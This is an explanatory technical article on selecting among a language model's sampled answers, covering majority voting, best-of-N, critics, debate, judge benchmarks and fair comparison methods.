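# Using separately prompted critics and tools to choose among a language model's candidate answers

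## Sampling several answers and choosing one

Large language models write a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a set of likely ones. A model given the same question twice can therefore produce different reasoning and different answers. Researchers and developers use this variation by sending a question many times, collecting the replies and reporting a single answer. The right answer is often among the replies, but outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so the answer has to be chosen some other way.

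*Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows eight replies to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is J. Three replies contain no readable answer, three give A, one gives F and one gives J. Counting votes therefore selects A, even though one reply is correct.

The model that writes the replies is the generator, and the replies, usually with their reasoning, form the candidate pool. The simplest way to choose from the pool is to pick the most common answer. Alternatively, a model called the judge can examine the candidates and score them, compare them, rank them, or rule each one correct or incorrect. For example, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, used a separate model call to rank anonymous candidates by merit.

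### Critics, tools and separate prompts

A judge can get help from a critic, a model call with its own prompt that looks for faults in a candidate and reports them to the judge. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a mathematical checking system that separates finding errors from judging them. To avoid missing errors, one agent breaks a solution into parts and lists every error it suspects. To avoid false alarms, a second agent takes the suspected errors one at a time and classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. One argument for this split is that models can often correct a reasoning error they failed to find once they are shown where it is.

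The other source of help is a tool check, which provides evidence about a candidate from outside the model, such as a program's output, a search result, or a proof checker's result (a proof checker is software that verifies formal proofs). Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that proof checkers and unit tests can pass or fail every sample automatically, whereas ordinary mathematical word problems have no comparable test.

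Some systems also use critics and tools to revise a single answer instead of choosing among several. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes three of them. In Self-Refine, a model comments on its own answer. In REFINER, a second model comments on it, and in Self-Debug, the feedback includes the results of running the code. All three systems give the feedback to a model, which writes another draft. Selection instead gives the feedback to a judge, which chooses among the unchanged candidates.

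"Separately prompted" means that the critic or judge runs in a fresh call, with its own instructions and without the generator's conversation. The call may go to the same model or a different one. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in both roles. The model first answered each question 200 times. In fresh calls, it was then given one response at a time and asked only whether that response was correct. Each response's score was the average of these verdicts. If several responses scored within 0.05 of the top score, further calls compared them in pairs. On one problem from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, 124 of the 200 responses gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The responses that answered 1 scored 0.36, and the correct response scored 0.98. This single problem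 was picked to illustrate the method, so it shows that the method can select a rare correct answer but not how often it does.

*VeriHarness* (2026) offers several reasons why a model might catch its own mistakes when asked again. A pool of candidates exposes disagreements that no single attempt encountered. A checker with a finished answer can also spend all its effort on one claim, looking up a source or redoing a calculation. A fresh call does not, however, change the model's underlying tendencies. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that when one session both wrote and checked a proof, the check inherited the reasoning behind the proof and tended to accept it. Using separate calls to the same model prevented this, but the checker still often missed subtle flaws in proofs the model had written. These observations come from building a system, not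 from a controlled comparison, but they distinguish the problem of a shared conversation, which a new prompt fixes, from the problem of shared habits of reasoning.

### Majority voting

Majority voting is the method that every other one has to beat. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for language models under the name self-consistency, and it has three steps:

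1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample many replies at random, instead of taking the single most likely continuation at each step.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply, ignore the reasoning, and report the answer that occurs most often.

If the final answers are a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer *a* for which the number of i with aᵢ = *a* is largest. The name "majority voting" is slightly misleading, because the winning answer needs more votes than any other answer but can have fewer than half of the total.

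Wang and colleagues hypothesized that agreement among sampled answers is a sign of correctness, because a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while faulty routes go wrong in different places and so end in different answers. Their results fit this hypothesis. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, scored 56.5% with a single reply and 74.4% when the most common answer was chosen from 40 samples per question. The gain required roughly forty times as much generation compute. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own reply, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong replies.

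The arithmetic is easiest to follow when only two answers are possible. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the number of samples n is odd. The vote is right when more than half the samples are, and *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the chance of that as

P(vote correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

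where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples are right. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. With p = 0.6 and five samples, the chance of exactly three right is 34.6%, of four 25.9% and of five 7.8%, which makes 68%. With fifteen samples it is 79%. If p is 0.4 the same sum gives 32% for five samples and 21% for fifteen. More votes make a good bet better and a bad bet worse.

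Real question sets mix the two cases and can behave in ways the average doesn't show. The last column below is for a set where half the questions have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.4. A single sample is right 60% of the time, as in the first column.

| Votes per question | Every question at 0.6 | Every question at 0.4 | Half at 0.8, half at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 63% |
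| 15 | 79% | 21% | 60% |
| Without limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the mixed set, voting improves accuracy slightly at first. As more samples are added, accuracy levels off on the easy questions but keeps falling on the hard ones, until voting does worse than a single reply. A larger vote therefore isn't guaranteed to help a model, even one that is right more than half the time on average.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without appearing in more than half the samples. If it turns up in 40% of samples and six wrong answers turn up in 10% each, it wins. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as samples accumulate, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, so on each question it ends up either always right or always wrong. They applied this to stored replies from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with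 256 replies to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it took more than half the samples on only 20%. So in most of the cases where the vote was right, it was right because the errors were scattered across different answers. If the errors all fall on one wrong answer, the correct answer again needs more than half the samples to win.

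The majority answer is also more likely to be correct when it wins by more votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the winner of a two-answer vote is correct as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is the probability that each voter is correct and d is the winner's lead in votes. Fourteen voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the split is 8 to 6. With five voters and p = 0.6, a 3–2 winner is correct 60% of the time, the same as a single sample, while a 5–0 winner is correct about 88% of the time. A judge therefore has the most room to help when the vote is close.

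Voting also requires a way to tell which answers agree. This is easy when replies end in a number such as "42", but two proofs or essays may agree in substance and share hardly a sentence. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which compares ways of checking research-level mathematics without an answer key, leaves out majority voting and restricts the method to problems where correctness is closely tied to a single short answer. For proofs, long reports and most software, some form of judging is the only option.

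### Best-of-N and the oracle ceiling

Best-of-N chooses by score instead of by vote count. The generator writes N candidates, a judge scores each one, and the candidate with the highest score is chosen. A correct answer that appears only once in a hundred samples can be chosen this way, which is almost impossible with voting. But a single wrong answer with an undeservedly high score can also be chosen, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy rose as they increased the pool to 400 candidates and fell beyond that. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the scoring model mistakenly rates highly.

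A selector can choose a correct answer only if the pool contains one. The share of questions whose pool contains at least one correct answer is called the oracle ceiling, because only an all-knowing selector would reach it every time. The selection gap is the difference between that ceiling and a real selector's accuracy. In the earlier unfavourable case, where each sample is right with probability 0.4, five samples include at least one correct answer 92% of the time, but the vote is right only 32% of the time. The ceiling can be misleading when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, any pool that contains both answers includes the correct one, even if the model guessed.

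On harder problems, there is a gap between how often the candidates include a correct answer and how often the selector chooses one, and this gap can widen with more samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 candidates on 441 problems raised the share with at least one correct candidate from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at 38%.

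### Where the methods come from, and why they matter for oversight

The first of these ideas to appear in its present form was a proposal for training AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer and then argue in short turns, after which a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The method depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Debate was meant to provide the training signal, and after training the systems could answer without debating.

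Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced trained answer-checkers in 2021. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. At test time the verifier scored 100 new candidates, and the highest-scoring one became the answer. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. A solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning was therefore still labelled correct, since the labels depended only on the final answer. Self-consistency followed in 2022 and needed no verifier, which is a large part of why it became the standard baseline.

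Choosing among answers is closely related to training models, because the same judgments can serve both purposes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains that when a human approves an answer in a debate, they also allocate reward to the system that gave it. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected trained models to take over most of this judging. A judge that accepts a wrong answer when choosing what to report causes one error, but if its verdicts serve as training labels, the same mistake rewards the model for that kind of answer, and the model may learn to produce more of them. How reliably a judge can tell right from wrong, and what helps it do so, therefore matters for oversight as well as accuracy.

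Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that a judge improves on a majority vote only if it reliably sides with the majority when the majority is right and also finds the correct minority answer when the majority is wrong. Judging also takes computation. In one set-up that Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) examined in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, each check could be up to twice as long as a solution. At that length, by their formula, one candidate with 32 checks uses as much computation as 65 unchecked candidates, which could be put to a vote instead. The test for a critic, a debate or a tool is therefore whether it raises accuracy above what a plain vote achieves with the same computation.

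## How selection methods are compared fairly

A system built from many model calls usually differs from a plain vote in several ways at once, so a higher score doesn't show which difference helped. The system may have a longer prompt, more samples, a critic and a different rule for picking the final answer. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) measured how much each part of one such system helped by adding the parts one at a time. On the task of saying which of two answers was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.6% with a bare prompt and 78.6% with the full system. A prompt telling the model to explain the topic as if teaching it accounted for 9.4 of the 14 points, a vote over ten such replies for 3.7, and a final critic for 0.9. Early tests suggested that about 3 of the 9.4 points came from a fixed output format that software could read reliably.

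### Fixed candidate pools and the selection gap

Researchers can isolate the effect of selection by generating the candidates once, storing them, and running every selection method on the same stored pools. All the methods then have the same oracle ceiling, and none can score higher by having better candidates. Ji and colleagues did this with 81,390 pools of eight candidates, five pools for each of 16,278 questions. They gained about seven points by combining votes with a judge's ranking, and because the pools were fixed, that gain came from the selection rule. Fixed pools don't work for methods in which models read and revise each other's answers, because those methods change the candidates.

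Suppose that 1,000 questions have stored pools and that 800 of the pools contain a correct answer. Majority voting gets 640 questions right and a judge gets 700. The vote's selection gap is 160 questions, or 16 percentage points, and the judge's is 100 questions. The share of the vote's gap that the judge recovers is

(judge − vote) / (ceiling − vote) = (700 − 640) / (800 − 640) = 60/160 = 37.5%.

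This share compares a gain with the largest gain possible. The same six-point gain would be all of the possible improvement if the ceiling were 70%, but less than a fifth of it if the ceiling were 96%. The share is negative when the judge does worse than the vote, and it varies widely when the ceiling is only slightly above the vote.

### Testing the questions where two methods disagree

Because both methods answered the same questions, the comparison can go question by question. The totals of 700 and 640 could arise like this:

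| | Vote right | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 600 | 100 |
| Judge wrong | 40 | 260 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 860 questions on which both methods are right or both are wrong, because they don't help show which method is better. Of the other 140, the judge gets 100 right and 40 wrong. If the methods were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 10 to 4, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

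Ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty. The standard error of the six-point difference is 1.2 points with the pairing, but it would be 2.1 points if the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 questions.

Repeated runs of the same question don't count as independent questions. Ji and colleagues ran each of 2,450 medical questions three times, for a total of 7,350 runs. To account for the repetition, they used a paired bootstrap, which draws new question sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the methods each time. Whenever a question was drawn, all three of its runs were included.

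Disagreement counts can also expose errors in a report. Morandi states that the critic and the ten-way vote disagreed on 24 of 350 items and that the critic was right on 18 of them. That is a net gain of 12 items, or 3.4 points, yet the reported scores differ by only 0.9 points, or three items. The critic gave unreadable replies on about five items, which counted as wrong, but five extra losses would not account for the gap. It is therefore uncertain how much the critic contributed in that experiment.

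### Labelling, preferring and choosing

Depending on the experiment, a judge labels a single answer correct or incorrect, picks between two answers, or chooses from a whole pool. Each task has its own measure.

For labelling, plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge is 80% accurate and never catches an error. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore used macro-F1. For each of the two labels,

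F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the answers that rightly received the label, FP those that wrongly received it, and FN those that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values. The judge that approves everything gets 160/180 = 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. Its 20 mistakes are all false endorsements, meaning incorrect answers accepted as correct.

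When a judge chooses between two answers, the measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better answer. When it ranks a pool of candidates, the equivalent is rank AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same pool. Random ordering gives 0.5. The calculation excludes pools whose candidates are all correct or all wrong, because they contain no correct and wrong candidates to compare.

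A judge that does well at one of these tasks may not do well at another. For example, a judge that scores every answer two points too high may label many wrong answers correct and still rank all the answers perfectly. Another may label answers fairly well but approve two conflicting ones in the same pool, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing from a pool, because a correct answer in a pool has to beat every wrong one. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each of seven wrong answers, it has only a 48% chance of beating all seven.

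A judge can have a high rank AUC and still never select the correct candidate. Suppose every pool of eight has one correct candidate and the judge always ranks it second. The rank AUC is 6/7, or 0.86, but the judge's first choice is always wrong. How much a ranking helps also depends on how well the vote already does. Ji and colleagues found the same average rank AUC, 0.849, for candidates from two settings of one generator, but in pools of sixteen the judge's first choice beat the vote by 37 points in one setting and by 3 in the other.

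### What JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 ask of a judge

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair. It contains 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, differences in style give a judge little help. A second model also marked the answers, and Tan and colleagues dropped those on which it disagreed with the automatic checker. These disagreements usually arose because the checker had rejected a correct answer for its formatting.

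The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It scores only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts. Tan and colleagues call this slightly better than random guessing, but that is true only in comparison with a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer after the swap, which would score 50%.

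The model that generates the answers affects how hard they are to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% when judging pairs of GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs of its own. A judge's score on another model's answers may therefore overstate how well it would select among its own.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to choosing from a pool. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In the first five, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Questions in the ties domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. The final score weights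 the six domains equally.

These sets of four still differ from a pool sampled from one generator. They always contain a good answer, and no wrong answer gains votes by being repeated. Malik and colleagues also produced some of the wrong answers deliberately, by telling models to insert subtle factual errors or by giving them a slightly altered question. Such errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a generator makes unprompted.

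Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict the usefulness of reward models, which are trained to score answers. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 candidates on seven other benchmarks. Average accuracy after selection correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train another model by reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results, and high scorers often failed if they came from a different base model than the model being trained. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores went with worse results after training.

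Judges have improved greatly since these benchmarks appeared. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists starting scores for Kimi-K3 of 93.5% on JudgeBench and 94.4% on RewardBench 2. The paper's JudgeBench percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 154, the size of the knowledge category, so they may cover only that category. GPT-4o had scored 50.7% on the same category. With scores this high, the benchmarks leave little room to tell the best judges apart, and a method that helped a weak judge in 2024 may add much less to a current one.

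### Controls

Even on fixed pools, a gain can have a duller explanation than the one its designers propose. Each control below removes one such explanation.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random candidate | Most candidates are right, so almost any choice would do well |
| The judge's rankings, shuffled | The selection rule produces the gain without any information from the judge |
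| A vote at a matched budget | Spending the same computation on more samples would do as well |
| Answers shown without arguments | The judge benefits from seeing the answers, and the arguments add nothing |
| A second defender in place of a critic | Any additional speaker would help, whether or not it looks for faults |
| Extra thinking tokens for the judge | Longer reasoning by the judge alone would do as well |

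Ji and colleagues found that picking a candidate at random gave the right answer 42.5% of the time, while voting gave it 63.8% of the time. When they shuffled the judge's rankings and took the top candidate, accuracy was again 42.5%, so any gain from the real rankings came from the judge's ordering.

Matching budgets is harder, and many comparisons don't do it. In a separate medical experiment by Ji and colleagues, a committee of five model instances that read each other's answers beat a five-answer vote by 1.1 points but used more than twice as many tokens. The result does not show whether a vote of about eleven answers would have matched the committee.

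A critic also has to outperform repeated calls to the judge alone. In Lail (2026), *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Averaging eight scores instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at about five times the cost. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, because a tie for the top score counted as wrong and averaging cut ties from 353 to 77 out of roughly 1,750 examples. A critic whose reports merely made scores more varied could raise accuracy in the same way.

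Longer reasoning also improves a judge's scores. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. A critic that adds five points to a judge's score at the low setting may therefore help no more than raising the setting would.

The two controls on arguments matter most for critics and debates. In a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Elasky and Nakasako compared judges that read a debate with judges that saw only the proposed answers. The judges that saw only the answers did as well or better in nearly every condition. Without that control, an improvement over an unaided judge would have looked like a benefit of debate.

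Elasky and colleagues tested a second defender on competitive-programming problems. Their baseline was consultancy, in which the judge hears only arguments for the proposed answer. Adding a second model that wrote and defended its own answer raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 for one pair of models, a difference that could be due to chance, and lowered it from 0.694 to 0.638 for another. Adding a second defender therefore did not substitute for adding a critic. The comparison is imperfect because the second defender argued for a different answer, and they did not run this control on their visual puzzles.

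The baseline also needs a good prompt. The original prompt in that study instructed the judge to distrust the defender and to work through an example of its own. With a simpler prompt, the score for one-sided defence rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while the score for debate barely changed, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 7. For a different family of models, the simpler prompt made every format worse, so no single prompt is a fair baseline for all judges.

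### Faulty answer keys

All these measurements depend on a correct answer key. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks, marks a program correct if it passes the task's tests. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. Their repairs raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points.

Some of the faults make a correct solution impossible. One task defines a range of dates as including both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test accepts only nine. Another requires three files in one folder to have the same name. A judge that approves a sound program for either task is marked wrong.

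Even random label errors make the difference between two judges look smaller than it is. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong, about the share of tasks with broken tests. A judge that is right 90% of the time will score only 78%, because it is counted as right when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15). A judge that is right 80% of the time will score 71%. The measured difference is seven points instead of ten, so detecting it takes more questions.

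Real faults in an answer key are not random, and they can favour one selection method over another. Elasky and colleagues point out that a critic can truthfully warn that a good program will fail its tests when the tests are wrong. A judge that follows the warning rejects the program, in agreement with the faulty key. A judge that sees only a defence of the program never receives the warning, so the fault affects the two methods differently.

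In a fuller review of all 1,140 tasks, Elasky and colleagues changed 768, left 368 alone and excluded four whose ambiguity they could not resolve without changing the problem. The review independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported. Language models did much of the review, using transcripts of debates about each task, so some repairs may have moved the answer key towards the answers models tend to give. As a safeguard, the benchmark's own reference solution had to pass every new test. This check does not catch tests that are too lenient or that reject other valid programs.

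## How a judge scores, compares and ranks candidates

A model can judge a pool in three ways, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. In pointwise judging, the judge reads one candidate at a time and scores it. In pairwise judging, it reads two and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it reads the whole pool and puts it in order. The number of calls depends on the method and the size of the pool:

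| Procedure | Calls for N candidates | N = 8 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate once | N | 8 | 200 |
| Knockout tournament | N − 1 | 7 | 199 |
| Compare every pair once | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 19,900 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 39,800 |
| Rank the whole pool | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The calls also differ in length. A scoring call contains one candidate, a comparison contains two, and a ranking call contains them all. Ranking two hundred solutions of 2,000 tokens each would put 400,000 tokens in the prompt, more than many models accept.

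*Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) reports that pairwise and listwise judging rank search documents much better than pointwise scoring. However, they cost more, and their results can depend on the order in which the documents appear. With a small pool, one ranking call can do as well as a full set of comparisons. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), a model ranked 15 test instances of an engineering design task, once in a single call and once through 105 pairwise comparisons. The single call took 98 seconds and cost $0.02, while the comparisons took 42 minutes and cost $0.47. Both rankings matched the reference order about equally well, with correlations of 0.864 and 0.854. This was one small set of items, so the result may not hold for pools of long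 solutions.

### Ties between scores

Pointwise scoring is simple and takes little compute, but judges often give several candidates the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and about 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Choosing the highest-scoring response, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

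A common check on a judge, the correlation between its scores and reference scores across all responses, would not have revealed this problem. For GPT-5, that correlation was 0.47, which looks moderately good, but within a prompt it was only 0.27. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help with choosing between responses to the same prompt.

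A judge's score can carry more information than the number it writes. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software can use those probabilities directly. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model wrote out a check of the solution before answering. They sampled K such checks, normally 32, and averaged the results:

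score = (1/K) Σ P(Yes | problem, solution, check i), summed over i = 1 to K.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a man who replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs him $10, and two other services cost $10 each, less 20% for buying them together, so he pays $26 and saves $34. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each", charged a total of $8 for the two other services and concluded that he saved $42. A conventional scoring model, which gives a number without writing out a check, scored this solution 0.999. A model that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015. When Zhang and colleagues used such a model to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to GSM8K problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

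Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied the same idea to a longer scale in July 2026, without training the judge. Their judge reads two candidates and grades each on a 20-level scale. Its score for a candidate is the average grade, weighted by the probability of each grade:

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ Σ Σ P(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g), summed over c = 1 to C, k = 1 to K and g = 1 to G.

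Here x is the task and τ is the candidate. The tokens v₁ to v_G stand for the possible grades, and φ maps each grade to its numerical value. C is the number of criteria, and K is the number of times the judge repeats the check.

Suppose a judge grading on a five-point scale assigns candidate A a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and assigns candidate B 55% and 45%. A judge would ordinarily report only its most likely grade, which is 5 for both candidates. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.60 for A and 4.55 for B, so A ranks slightly higher.

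Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. An ordinary judge gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons, while the weighted scores never tied. As the number of grade tokens in the calculation rose from 1 to 20, the judge's accuracy at scoring a successful attempt above a failed one rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

In one case, two attempts each produced a faster version of a database query, but only one properly checked that the results stayed the same. The judge compared them 100 times. With whole-number grades from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied the two 88 times. When the grades were averaged, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the judge favoured the correct attempt 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-level scale. Breaking the 88 ties by coin flip would have given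 about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities contained useful information.

Another experiment by Kwok and colleagues gives less support to the method. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities for models such as GPT-5.5, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities are available, score it. This combination was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But 10.9% of the GPT-5.5 comparisons were ties, which counted as failures. Breaking them by coin flip would have raised GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4%, so the whole advantage could come from avoiding ties.

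### Averaging scores and adding criteria

Asking the judge to score each candidate several times also breaks ties, because averages take more values than single scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, extended the earlier averaging experiment on RewardBench 2 to Anthropic's models. They also tried adding a sentence to the judge's prompt for each type of question. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. They chose the sentences before collecting any data, so they could not tune them to the results.

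| Judge | One score | One score, with criterion | Average of eight | Average of eight, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | – | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |

The highest score, 85.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, at 1.3 times the cost of a single round of scoring by GPT-5.4. Lail and Markham describe this as a gain of 13.5 points, but they measure it from Claude Sonnet 4.6's single-score result, so it includes the effect of changing models. The criterion raised Haiku's own score by only one point, which is within the margin of error.

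A criterion can also make a judge less accurate. On the 183 mathematics questions, adding the criterion sentence raised GPT-5.4's single-score accuracy from 61.2% to 73.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3%. A prompt that helps one judge therefore needs retesting before it is used with another. RewardBench 2 labels each question by type, but a system without such labels would first have to work out which criterion to use.

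Part of the gain from averaging comes from breaking ties that would have counted as wrong. With single scores, GPT-5.4 tied 20.4% of the time and picked a wrong answer 7.9% of the time. With averages of eight scores, it tied 4.5% of the time and picked a wrong answer 14.0% of the time, so averaging turned many ties into correct choices but some into wrong ones. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one wrong answer, breaking ties by coin flip would have given about 82% accuracy with single scores and 84% with averages, a gain of about two points instead of ten.

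Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the gain from averaging eight. Averaging also raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output nearly deterministic, because the model's scores still varied between calls. Lail and Markham turned off the models' extended reasoning throughout, so these results don't show how much averaging would help a judge that reasons at length before scoring.

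Kwok and colleagues found smaller gains with scores that never tied. Raising the number of repeated checks from 1 to 16 increased accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came early. Repetition averages out random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

They also judged whether an attempt succeeded by three separate criteria: whether it met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. Using any one criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%.

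### Comparing candidates in pairs

A judge rarely declares a tie when it compares two responses directly, because it is asked for a preference. Landesberg tested this by having GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways, first by scoring each response alone and then by comparing the two. With direct comparison, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, up from 21.1%.

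The way ties are counted does not fully explain this gain. When Landesberg counted each tie as half right, the expected result of a coin flip, accuracy still rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. On pairs where GPT-5 had given both responses the same score but the reference favoured one, direct comparison picked the favoured response 78.5% of the time. However, the set included 500 easy pairs, each containing a deliberately unhelpful response, and direct comparison did not always help in tests with four candidates and a limited number of calls.

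With more than two candidates, a system has to combine the pairwise comparisons into one choice. The simplest way is to compare every pair and select the candidate with the most wins. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons then grows as N² for N candidates, whereas with a sorting algorithm it grows as N log N.

A knockout tournament needs even fewer comparisons, but one mistake can eliminate the best candidate. If the only correct answer in a pool of eight has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, it wins all three rounds 73% of the time. Judges can also be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The top candidate in a knockout or a sort can then depend on which candidates are compared first.

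Kwok and colleagues use a pivot tournament, which concentrates the comparisons on the strongest candidates:

1. Arrange the N candidates in a random circle and compare each one with the next. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so any preference for a position cancels out on average.
2. Choose the k candidates with the best average results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another, skipping pairs already compared.
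4. Select the candidate with the best average result across all its comparisons.

Each result is a fraction instead of a win or a loss. Once the scores R have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, candidate i's result against candidate j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))).

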